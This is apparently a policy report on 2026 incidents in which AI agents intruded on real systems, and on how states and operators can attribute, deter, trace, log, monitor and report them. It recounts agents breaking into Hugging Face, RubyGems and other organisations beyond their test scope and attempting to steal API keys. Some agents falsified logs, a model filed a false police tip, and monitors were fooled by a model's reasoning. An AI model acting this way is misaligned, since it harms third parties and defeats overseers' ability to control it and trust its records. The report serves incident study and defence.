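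To find out what triggered the behaviour, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it fill in the rest. Critics objected that a model trained on many such commands would naturally supply an address, sometimes one of Alibaba's. Cohere says the original attempt happened without this prompting, and it published the raw records so that others could check. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* reports that one sceptic who examined the records accepted that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but found no confirmation of a backdoor or deliberate concealment. Cohere sells competing models to governments and could gain from distrust of Chinese ones, so the published records are more valuable than its interpretation of them.

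The case quickly became political. The week before, the US Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. On 18 November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds cited the Qwen case in a letter warning of growing AI-enabled cyber threats. A government that already expects hostile behaviour from a rival's technology will start with a higher estimate of the likelihood of an attack, and ambiguous evidence will do little to lower it.

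### When there are several suspects

A victim's suspicion of one country also affects what other countries can do without facing retaliation. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies this effect in a mathematical model of cyberattacks.

The model has one defender and several potential attackers. When one of them gets an opportunity to strike, it compares what it would gain with the retaliation it expects. The defender then sees an unreliable signal about whether an attack occurred and who was responsible. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the signal with its beliefs about how aggressive each party is, then decides whether to retaliate. Retaliation recovers some of the defender's loss if it hits the guilty party and adds to that loss if it hits the wrong one.

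The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can see an attack where there was none (a false alarm), miss a real one (a detection failure) or blame the wrong attacker (misidentification). Baliga and colleagues give real examples of each. In a false alarm in 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to enter its voter database, but hackers hired by the party's Michigan branch had been simulating an attack. In a case of misidentification in 1998, the US Department of Defense initially blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and sent a strike team there. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

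The model's central result is that aggression by one party encourages the others. Suppose countries A and B are the only suspects, and the defender retaliates when it is at least 60 per cent sure who attacked. Out of ten intrusions with similar traces, A carried out four and B six, so the defender retaliates against B. If A carries out 12 intrusions and B still six, B's share falls to a third. The defender blames A instead, and B can attack more freely. Russian hackers seem to have exploited this. According to American authorities, they used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, because North Korea was already a leading suspect.

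Better detection can weaken deterrence if the additional attacks it finds are hard to trace. Suppose ten detected intrusions have the same traces and A is responsible for seven of them, so the defender retaliates against A. A new sensor finds ten more with those traces, four by A and six by B. A's share drops to 55 per cent, and the defender no longer retaliates. Better detection strengthens deterrence if it catches more attacks without making the attackers harder to identify, or if it reduces false alarms. Even missing an attack is better for deterrence than blaming the wrong party, because mistaken attributions make every accusation less reliable.

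Demanding more certainty can also backfire. Suppose that A carries out 70 of 100 intrusions and the defender, being 70 per cent sure each time, retaliates against A after all of them. A new forensic test then proves A's guilt in 40 cases but is inconclusive in the other 60. A carried out 30 of those 60, so the defender is only 50 per cent sure in each and does not retaliate. It no longer punishes A for other people's attacks, but it now retaliates after only 40 of A's 70 attacks (57 per cent), which gives A more reason to attack.

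A defender does better if it can commit to a retaliation policy in advance. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), an essay for policymakers, Baliga and colleagues recommend aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and restraint when it is not.

The model does not include accidents caused by AI agents, but they would be like attacks from a party that no threat can deter. As these accidents become more common, any given intrusion is less likely to be deliberate, and a real attacker can hide among them more easily. Mistaking an accident for an attack is also a kind of false alarm. If operators report their accidents promptly, there will be fewer of these false alarms, and threats against deliberate attackers should work better. So even a government that cares only about deterring its enemies has a reason to encourage honest reports of accidents.

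### Accidents between parties that keep meeting

States deal with each other repeatedly, so each response affects what comes next. Game theorists often study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In a simple strategy called tit for tat, a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. This punishes defection and rewards cooperation, but it works poorly when accidents happen.

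Suppose two players use tit for tat and one defects by mistake. The other retaliates in the next round, the first player retaliates for that, and they keep taking turns defecting. Only another mistake can break the pattern, and it may instead leave both players defecting every round until the next mistake. In the long run, however rare the mistakes are, each player cooperates only half the time.

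*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) tested remedies for mistakes in a computer tournament where 1 per cent of moves went wrong. A generous version of tit for tat left 10 per cent of defections unpunished. If both players do this, an accidental defection leads to nine retaliations on average before one of them forgives. Forgiving a third of defections would cut the average to two, but would make the forgiving player easier to exploit. Generosity worked very well against strategies that had not adapted to mistakes.

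A contrite version did even better against strategies that had adapted. A contrite player that defects by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation without retaliating in turn, so cooperation resumes after a single punishment. For a state, this could mean admitting that its agent caused the harm and accepting a limited penalty without complaint. But the state must know that its agent was responsible. A wrongly blamed country has nothing to be contrite about and will regard the punishment as an attack.

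These results favour forgiveness, but Green and Porter (1984) found a reason to punish even when everybody knows that nobody cheated. Their *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* is about a cartel whose members have secretly agreed to limit production and keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price might mean that somebody cheated or that demand fell by chance. Whenever the price falls low enough, the firms abandon the agreement for a fixed period, then return to it.

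Suppose a firm would gain 6 by cheating (G in the earlier formula) and lose 20 in a price war (S), and that cheating raises the chance of a price war from 10 per cent (q) to 50 per cent (p). The expected extra punishment is (0.5 − 0.1) × 20 = 8, more than the gain, so nobody cheats. Price wars still break out in 10 per cent of periods, and every firm knows that bad luck caused them. But if the firms excused low prices for that reason, cheating would become profitable and the agreement would collapse.

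The same argument applies to a government that forgives every intrusion its rivals describe as an accident. But retaliation between states can do much more damage than a price war. The firms' punishment is a return to ordinary competition, and everyone knows when it will end. Retaliation by cyberattack or missile strike has no agreed end, and the other side may strike back. If each act of retaliation causes a loss of 20 and has a 5 per cent chance of starting a conflict that causes a further loss of 2,000, the average loss is 120. If accidents trigger retaliation in 10 per cent of periods, the average loss per period is 12, compared with 2 without the risk of conflict, even though nobody has attacked. The larger loss deters attacks more strongly, but both sides also suffer it after accidents.

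Firms in the cartel cannot find out why the price fell, but governments can often investigate an intrusion. Green and Porter's result therefore supports a mild, fixed response, such as suspending a joint project for six months, when the cause remains unclear. It is a poor argument for military retaliation, especially before an investigation.

### The false excuse of malfunction

An attacker who uses an AI agent can claim that the agent malfunctioned. If victims believe this excuse nine times out of ten, even an attacker they always identify faces only a 10 per cent chance of punishment, which was too low to deter the attack in the earlier example.

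Victims have mistaken attacks for malfunctions before. Baliga and colleagues describe the Stuxnet worm, which made centrifuges fail at an Iranian nuclear facility for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by people inside the country, until European researchers found the worm. The cause of an autonomous weapon's failure could be just as hard to identify. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists coding errors, human mistakes, hacking and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the possible causes. If a missile appears to hit the wrong target, any of these might be the reason, or its owner might have chosen the target and lied about it.

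A state's claim that an incident was an accident is almost no evidence by itself, because guilty and innocent states would both make it. Evidence is useful if it is easier to produce after a real accident than after an attack.

| Evidence | What would support an accident | How an attacker might fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and full transcripts | The agent had an unrelated task, and its steps lead from that task to the intrusion | Forge the records or withhold some |
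| What the agent touched | The files matter to its task more than to the state | Choose a cover task close to the real target |
| Earlier internal warnings | Alerts about similar behaviour predate the intrusion | Backdate them |
| A repeat of the task on an isolated network | The model sometimes misbehaves in the same way | Train the model to misbehave |
| Conduct afterwards | The operator stops the agent, deletes the stolen data and helps the victim | Keep a secret copy of the data |

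OpenAI could offer much of this evidence after the July intrusion. It had transcripts, messages between agents and warnings from May and June, and Hugging Face had its own record of which files the agents opened. Evidence the victim already holds is especially useful because the suspect cannot alter it. Outside investigators can also help, but they need access to the full records rather than a selection made by the suspect.

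A state might refuse to hand over transcripts even after an accident, because they could reveal military secrets or weaknesses in its systems. Refusal is therefore only weak evidence of guilt. The two sides could appoint an examiner they both trust to read the transcripts and report only on whether anyone ordered the intrusion.

It would be harder to expose a state that deliberately released a poorly controlled agent near a rival's networks and hoped it would do damage, because the transcripts could be authentic and contain no order to attack. A pattern of accidents might still reveal its intent. If one in ten of the state's accidents would normally hit the rival's military, the chance of three in a row doing so would be one in a thousand, provided the accidents were independent. Claiming that the damage was accidental would also help the state less if it had to pay for the damage either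 way. A victim that rejects the claim still has to meet the legal conditions for countermeasures before using them.

### Agreements for explaining accidents

Governments can agree in advance to warn each other about accidents. In a 1971 agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that might lead to war. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems if these created the same danger, and to give notice of planned missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. If a country's weapon was involved in an accident, that country had to try to make the weapon harmless.

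The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 covered routine encounters between American and Soviet warships, which had collided or passed dangerously close to each other in the 1960s. The two governments agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other, use common signals and avoid simulating attacks by aiming weapons at the other side. Naval officers also met every year to discuss incidents. Such rules make evidence of intent more informative, because an aimed gun is a more serious warning when ships don't routinely aim at each other.

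*AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems, particularly at sea and in the air. It would set rules for how such systems behave around each other and reduce doubt about whether a human intended their actions. Such an agreement is easier to apply to ships and aircraft than to software agents, because a navy can usually see whose drone has come too close, while the owner of an agent inside a computer network may be unknown.

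In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House announced the channel and a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

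US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

Experts who spoke to VOA differed widely on what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Triolo's threshold, the channel could carry frequent warnings about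 minor intrusions, which would give officials practice in using it but might lead them to overlook an urgent message. Chan's threshold would reserve the channel for emergencies, but might exclude an intrusion into a military network that did no visible damage and still looked like preparation for war.

Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise an official might receive a call from the other country and know nothing about the accident. But a reporting rule would not have led to a prompt explanation in July, because OpenAI did not yet know its agents were responsible.

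## Tracing an action to a system and a responsible party

OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Four months passed before anyone publicly connected OpenAI's agents to an earlier incident at RubyGems, a library of free software. Until someone traces an incident to the responsible party, the victim has nobody to ask for an explanation or repair, and a government may blame the wrong country.

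Tracing means using technical evidence to find out which system acted, who ran it and why it acted. It involves five questions:

1. Which machine or account carried out the action?
2. Which running copy of an agent (an instance) was using that machine or account?
3. Which model powered the instance?
4. Who developed the model, and who operated the agent?
5. Did the operator direct the action, did an outsider hijack the agent, or did nobody direct it?

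The victim usually holds the evidence for the first question. The last question matters most for retaliation, and the operator holds most of the evidence for it.

### The RubyGems incident

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers share packages of Ruby code. On 11 and 12 May 2026, new accounts flooded it with packages, and the registry stopped accepting new users for four days. Maciej Mensfeld of Mend.io, a company that helps secure RubyGems, called it a "major malicious attack", and The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody knew who had carried it out.

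Observers disagreed about what was happening. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported that the registry's maintainers first announced a DDoS attack, an attempt to overwhelm a service with traffic. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described an attack on the registry's engineers. The security company Socket found that many packages contained meeting calendars and agendas from three London councils, all already public online. It suggested that the packages might be spam, an experiment with a self-spreading program, a deliberate test of the registry or a misdirected data collector, which was the closest guess.

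On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, traced the flood of packages on RubyGems to agents running inside OpenAI. They followed up on Jonas Wiedermann-Möller's discovery that agents had probably uploaded packages there. They counted more than 2,000 packages over the two days in May and another 83 on 18 June. They relied on the public packages and had no access to OpenAI's records.

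A program for detecting AI-written text classified the tested packages as machine-made, which suggests that an AI system wrote them but doesn't show whose system it was. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed it as their author. But anyone could have added those letters, including an attacker who wanted to blame OpenAI.

The most useful clue was a second incident in May, when agents took over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. The packages uploaded to RubyGems in June looked for 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, and the packages uploaded in May looked for similar material by the same methods. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a blog post with the same title as the report, Willison (2026) finds this link the most convincing. The wiki report came out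 only in September, so an impostor in June would have had to find the wiki independently and copy what its agents were looking for.

OpenAI confirmed its involvement on the day the report appeared. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI confirms AI agents targeted coding site RubyGems during testing*, a spokesperson said that the company's agents had used the platform to reach the internet and to "carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* adds that OpenAI had told the agents to fill in spreadsheets and write reports.

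That statement identifies the operator but does not address the researchers' finding that agents also tried to steal other users' API keys, the secret codes that let software publish under a user's name. *RubyGems May Attack* (Adlam, 2026) reports that RubyGems found no evidence that these attempts succeeded. RubyGems also said it could not establish from its own evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. It had records of accounts and packages, and whoever creates either can choose a false name.

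Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison sees two possible explanations, that OpenAI still could not find the incident in its logs after the Hugging Face intrusion, or that it knew and kept quiet. The first would be a failure of tracing and the second a failure of accountability, but the public evidence does not show which occurred. OpenAI has since notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' behaviour, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

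### Where the chain breaks

| Question | Evidence that helps | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine or account | Network addresses, login records | The victim and its service providers |
| Agent instance | Transcripts, credentials issued to one agent | The operator or the company hosting the agent |
| Model | Records of each request and the model version that answered it | The model provider |
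| Developer and operator | Customer accounts, contracts, bills | Model and cloud providers |
| Who directed the action | Instructions, everything the agent read, the full transcript | Mostly the operator |

A network address may belong to an intermediary. The RubyGems agents fetched the council pages through RubyDoc.info, a separate site that produces documentation for Ruby packages. A council that checked its visitor records would have found RubyDoc.info's addresses, although nobody there had done anything wrong. Account names were no more useful, because the agents created a new account every two or three minutes.

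An agent can use many accounts or share one with many other agents. Agents can also pass login credentials to one another, as they did in July, so an investigator needs the operator's transcripts to learn which instance found a password and which used it.

The model is also hard to identify from outside, as Hugging Face found. Identifying it helps determine what needs fixing, because a fault in a model may affect every customer who uses it, while badly chosen permissions may affect only one.

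Several parties may be responsible for what a single agent does. Dickinson Wright lists the developer, the vendor that turned the model into a product, the business that gave the agent access to its systems, and the employee who started the agent, perhaps without telling the IT department. Tracing the agent to the business's account does not show which of them made the mistake.

The last question requires the most complete records. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files after reading a web page. If the page contained hidden instructions, an outsider hijacked the agent. But the page may have changed by the time anyone looks, so unless the operator saved what the agent read, a hijacking could leave the same evidence as an uninstructed action.

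If each of the five answers is 90 per cent likely to be right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is only 59 per cent. But investigators do not always need all five. Kitts and colleagues identified the company without knowing which instances or models had acted. That can be enough for a victim who wants an explanation, but a government considering retaliation also has to rule out a hijacking.

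Even successful tracing may have no consequences. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven cyber operations that governments or investigators had linked to states. The technical evidence of who was responsible was comparatively strong, but almost no legal consequences or compensation followed.

### Proving why an agent acted

Investigators may be unable to reproduce an AI incident because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. A report from a NIST workshop on AI incidents identifies this problem, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The workshop, held on 14 May, had more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society.

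Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and one different choice early in a long task can change what an agent does later. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in one run out of 500. An investigator who repeats the task 100 times has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it, and would need about 1,500 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the behaviour occurred in one in 100,000 actions, the upper limit Cohere reported for the Qwen model, the investigator would need to observe about 300,000 actions for the same chance.

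Investigators can also use repeated tests to compare possible causes. Suppose the agent does harm in 30 of 1,000 runs when it reads a suspicious web page, and in 10 of 1,000 when it does not. If the page never prevents harm, about two thirds of the harmful runs with the page would have been harmless without it. But nobody can tell whether the original accident would have happened without the page. Whether a two-in-three probability is enough to attribute the accident to the page depends on the court's standard of proof.

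Investigators can't rely on an agent's later explanation of why it acted, because the explanation is newly generated text and can be plausible without describing what caused the action. If they ask in a new session, the agent may have no record of what happened. Reasoning text from the time of the action is more useful, but a model may not act on its written reasoning, as the Qwen case showed.

An agent's description of its own work can also mislead. According to Willison, one RubyGems agent labelled its code a "malicious crawler". The program was collecting public council documents for an office task. The label would be close to a confession if a human programmer had written it, but coming from an agent it is weak evidence of what any person intended.

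Participants in the NIST workshop also discussed evidence that is split among several companies. Model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may each control some of the technical records, and buying AI through intermediaries can make those records harder to obtain. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, prompt notice of incidents and commitments to preserve evidence. These clauses would help a vendor's customers more than outside victims. RubyGems was not OpenAI's customer in the tests that harmed it, so it would need a law, a court order or OpenAI's cooperation to see the transcripts.

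Choosing the right procedure can depend on knowing who directed an action. In its workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, NIST planned one line of work on cyberattacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction, but an investigator may not know at first which kind of incident has occurred. NIST now proposes to update its main incident response guide, and the new version could cover both kinds. It is also considering changes to its guidance on keeping logs and sharing information about threats.

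### Identifiers and signed credentials

Before these incidents, researchers had proposed ways to make agents easier to trace. In 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Alan Chan and co-authors, examined agent identifiers, monitoring while agents run, and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems*, also published that year, proposed giving each instance of an AI system its own identifier, as each aircraft has, and attaching information for the people who deal with that instance. Someone harmed by an agent could use the identifier to find out whom to contact. In 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* included identifiers in a wider set of shared systems outside the agents, along with ways to tie an agent's actions to its user.

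A written name alone is weak evidence, as the "oai" packages show. A signed credential is harder to forge. An issuer, such as the company hosting the agent, checks who the operator is and gives the agent a credential that identifies the instance. The agent then signs each request with a secret key. The receiving website uses the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the request. If something goes wrong, the website gives the identifier to the issuer, which looks up the operator.

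Parts of this system already exist. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published a method for signing web requests in 2024. In 2025 it set up a working group on signatures for automated visitors to websites, and OpenAI began signing web requests from its ChatGPT agent. Participants at the NIST workshop also called for tighter control over the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use.

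A valid signature shows that a request came from someone or something with access to the key, but not that the operator wanted the action. Requests from a hijacked agent would still carry a valid signature, as would requests from anyone who stole the key.

Signatures can also be lost when requests pass through intermediaries. If a RubyGems agent had signed its requests, the signature would not automatically have appeared on the requests that RubyDoc.info's computers then sent to the councils. Each intermediary would have to pass along the agent's identifier.

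A missing identifier should count as only weak evidence of hostile intent, even if most ordinary agents eventually carry one. Investigators would then have reason to suspect an intruder without an identifier, but an agent that strays outside its permitted channels may also lose its identifier, which would make an accident look more like an attack than it does now.

Websites could give operators a strong reason to adopt identifiers by rejecting all unidentified agents. But the websites would first have to distinguish agents from people, and a public registry that required everyone to prove their identity might lose legitimate users.

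### Logs that the agent cannot change

Investigators can use an identifier to find the operator, but they need records to establish what happened. A useful log includes the time of each action, the instance and model version, the instructions in force, what the agent had read, and the result. Ordinary security monitoring does not capture all of this, so participants at the NIST workshop recommended recording activity at the "reasoning layer", where a model processes information and chooses its next step.

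The log must be outside the agent's control, or the agent may falsify it, as some agents did in July. One solution is to send each entry immediately to a separate computer where the agent can add entries but not edit or delete them. A rogue agent might still avoid the logging system, so investigators also need records from the network and from the services the agent contacted.

The operator may also have a reason to change the records. To make changes detectable, the logging software can calculate a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from each entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash. An operator that regularly deposits the latest hash with an outside body cannot secretly rewrite earlier entries or add fake warnings dated months earlier. The hashes do not prove that the log was complete or truthful when it was written.

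Nayak and colleagues' scoring system for state cyber weapons includes auditability. A weapon gets zero if no record of its individual actions survives, and the top score if its operator logs those actions and keeps the logs, and a body outside the unit that used the weapon can review them. The same standard would suit civilian AI agents.

Records help only if somebody keeps them long enough. ThreatRoundup's *One Push Key Was All It Took to Run Code on RubyGems.org* (2026) describes a separate security flaw that RubyGems disclosed in November 2026. The maintainers checked 29,100 packages from the previous month and found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, but they could not rule out earlier misuse because they had not kept older logs. A company that deleted its records after 30 days would have lost those from the May flood long before researchers traced it in September.

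Investigators can compare an operator's logs with records from its model and cloud providers. A model provider can log which customer sent each request and which model processed it, and a cloud company can log which customer rented a machine. This check is weaker when one company is both developer and operator, as OpenAI was in its tests, because that company holds most of the evidence.

### Identifying who rents computing power

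Banks must check their customers' identities, and governments could require the same of companies that rent out computing power. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such a scheme in 2023 for providers of the large amounts of computing power used to develop advanced AI. A provider would verify each customer's identity before renting out the chips. For tracing, the provider would also have to record which machines each customer used and when. An investigator with a machine's network address could then ask the provider, through a lawful process, who had rented it.

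Checking the identities of only very large computing customers would miss many agents, since running an existing model usually takes far less computing power than training a new one. Checking every small customer too would catch more agents, but it would cost more and require collecting far more personal information. A customer could still use a shell company or a stolen identity, and the provider might know that a machine was busy without knowing what the agent on it was doing.

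### Agents that nobody can trace

Tracing is hardest when an operator downloads an openly released model and runs it on a private machine. No model provider receives the requests, no cloud company rents out the computer, and the operator can delete the logs. A developer could build an identifier into the software, but the operator could remove it. The victim may have only a network address, which could belong to an intermediary in another country.

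An agent may also keep running after it loses its connection to a known operator. An employee might leave a company without shutting down an agent that still has a paid account, or the company might close. Payment records may show who last funded the agent. Those records would not identify a funder if the agent runs on computing power that nobody knowingly provides, such as a hacked server. Victims would then need another source of compensation.

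Identifying every agent would seriously threaten users' privacy. Agents can read private messages, book medical appointments and search for legal advice, so a complete record of an agent's actions could reveal most of its user's life. A government could use the same system to track journalists or political opponents. *Visibility into AI Agents* itself raises concerns about the effects of such measures on privacy and the concentration of power.

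A less intrusive scheme would give an agent a different random identifier for each website. The issuer would keep the list linking those identifiers to a person or company, and would open a record only after a lawful request about a specific incident. Websites could not easily combine their records to follow one user, but hackers or officials who obtained the issuer's list could. Dividing the information between two organisations would reduce that danger but slow investigations. Governments could also limit the requirement to actions with greater potential for harm. According to *IDs for AI Systems*, identifiers are most justified where a system could have a large impact, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people.

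## Monitoring, stopping and reporting accidents

An operator can act before an accident happens by keeping an AI agent away from systems its task doesn't require, noticing when it goes beyond those limits, and switching it off. Unlike threats of retaliation, these measures don't depend on anyone fearing punishment.

Monitoring has to work quickly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations while they were supposed to be attacking simulated targets. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours, so an alarm in the first hour would have cut most of them short. But in one case the model published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so that it was online. To prevent harm that fast, the operator has to block the action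 before the agent takes it.

### The ten US practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing incidents and responding when prevention fails. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say they may also suit organisations that use such agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA is particularly concerned with unreleased agents that have reduced safeguards. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes all ten practices.

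| Stage | What the agencies ask for | What they leave to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | (1) Technical limits on what agents can reach, clear instructions and a way to stop them; (2) trained staff, drills, a channel for outside reports and independent auditors | How much risk is acceptable, which senior leaders decide |
| Detect | (3) Monitoring of the agent, its software, its machines and its network; (4) tests of the monitors, and protection against interference by agents | Where each agent's boundary lies |
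| Respond | (5) Preserved evidence, with humans checking the key facts; (6) shutdown of the agents involved, a pause for similar ones and cancelled credentials | How much evidence an investigation needs |
| Recover | (7) Proof that containment works before agents restart | How much remaining risk to accept |
| Report | (8) Notice to affected parties; (9) notice to government; (10) public disclosure | Anything that existing law doesn't already require |

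The preparation stage includes telling agents plainly what is in scope. In the Anthropic incidents, the instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and set no limits on where they could look for the hidden information they had to find. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions would probably have kept the models off the internet. But nobody can list every forbidden action in advance, so NIST, NSA and CISA also ask for technical limits, and tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often.

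CISA's own experience shows why the channel for outside reports matters. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes how a researcher at the security company GitGuardian found CISA's access keys in a public code repository. Nine warning emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem only when a journalist asked about it in May 2026. A victim who notices a stray agent could have the same trouble reaching its operator.

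Detecting accidents is hard mainly because there are so many transcripts to check. After its first disclosure, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. A simple first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four incidents involving seven runs. No team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts, so operators have to rely partly on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

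Adding a second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of incidents will both miss only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but they can still both miss nearly 10 per cent if the same evidence misleads them. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that most worries the company, because it accepted the model's mistaken account of its situation. The agencies want organisations to test their monitors for such failures and to check findings with models from a different family than the one under investigation.

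After a monitor raises the alarm, cutting off one computer may not stop an AI agent, because the agent can act through several tools and connected services. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop discussed this problem. To stop the agent, the operator also has to cancel its permissions and credentials. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the participants also warned that agent failures could unfold faster than people can respond. This is a reason for automatic shutdown, but stopping an agent halfway through a payment or while it is moving a machine could itself cause an accident. The operator has to work out beforehand how to stop the agent safely.

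For recovery, the agencies ask organisations to check before a restart that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. This check addresses a mistake that OpenAI seems to have made in July. It resumed its cyber tests two days after taking the affected server offline, and agents soon reached the internet. If an incident happens during training, the repair should also avoid teaching the model to hide the behaviour better.

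At the reporting stage, the agencies ask operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including parties that were not its final target. RubyDoc.info, which the RubyGems agents used as an intermediary, would be one such party. Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the incident at affected organisations. After operators have met their legal duties, the agencies invite them to send details of control incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. Public disclosure should come as early as feasible "where appropriate". Ignoring these recommendations breaks no law, but The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

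### How long accidents went unnoticed

Several operators found their accidents only after weeks or months.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Operator learned of it | Operator told those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
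| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic and Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Google and three companies | May | End of July | Not stated | 18 September |

Anthropic began looking for breaches on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified all three breaches by the next day, so some of the evidence had been in its files for three months or more. Neither of the first two victims it reached had noticed anything. The most serious breach gave the model access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

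This first search missed some transcripts, including those of a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The incident went unnoticed for at least six months, until Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for outside investigators. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* emphasises the scale of the wider search that followed.

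In the same September assessment, Anthropic corrected its July account, which had said that the models attacked real organisations because they believed everything was simulated. After closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. The company regretted making such strong claims so early. The July report was still worth publishing, because victims need to know quickly that somebody has their data, and an explanation of the models' behaviour can follow later.

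Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages, not during a cybersecurity test. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention filling in forms. Police software treated the tip as spam. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems.

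Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The first 72 days were a failure of monitoring, so faster reporting could have saved at most nine of the 81 days.

At Google, too, the longer delay may have been in detecting the breaches, but the company also chose to stay silent. In May its Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a test conducted by Irregular, the security firm that also ran the tests behind Anthropic's breaches. Irregular said internet access had been left open unintentionally. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google about the breaches at the end of July, but that Google disclosed nothing until The Wall Street Journal asked in September, about seven weeks later. A Google spokesperson said the company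 had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

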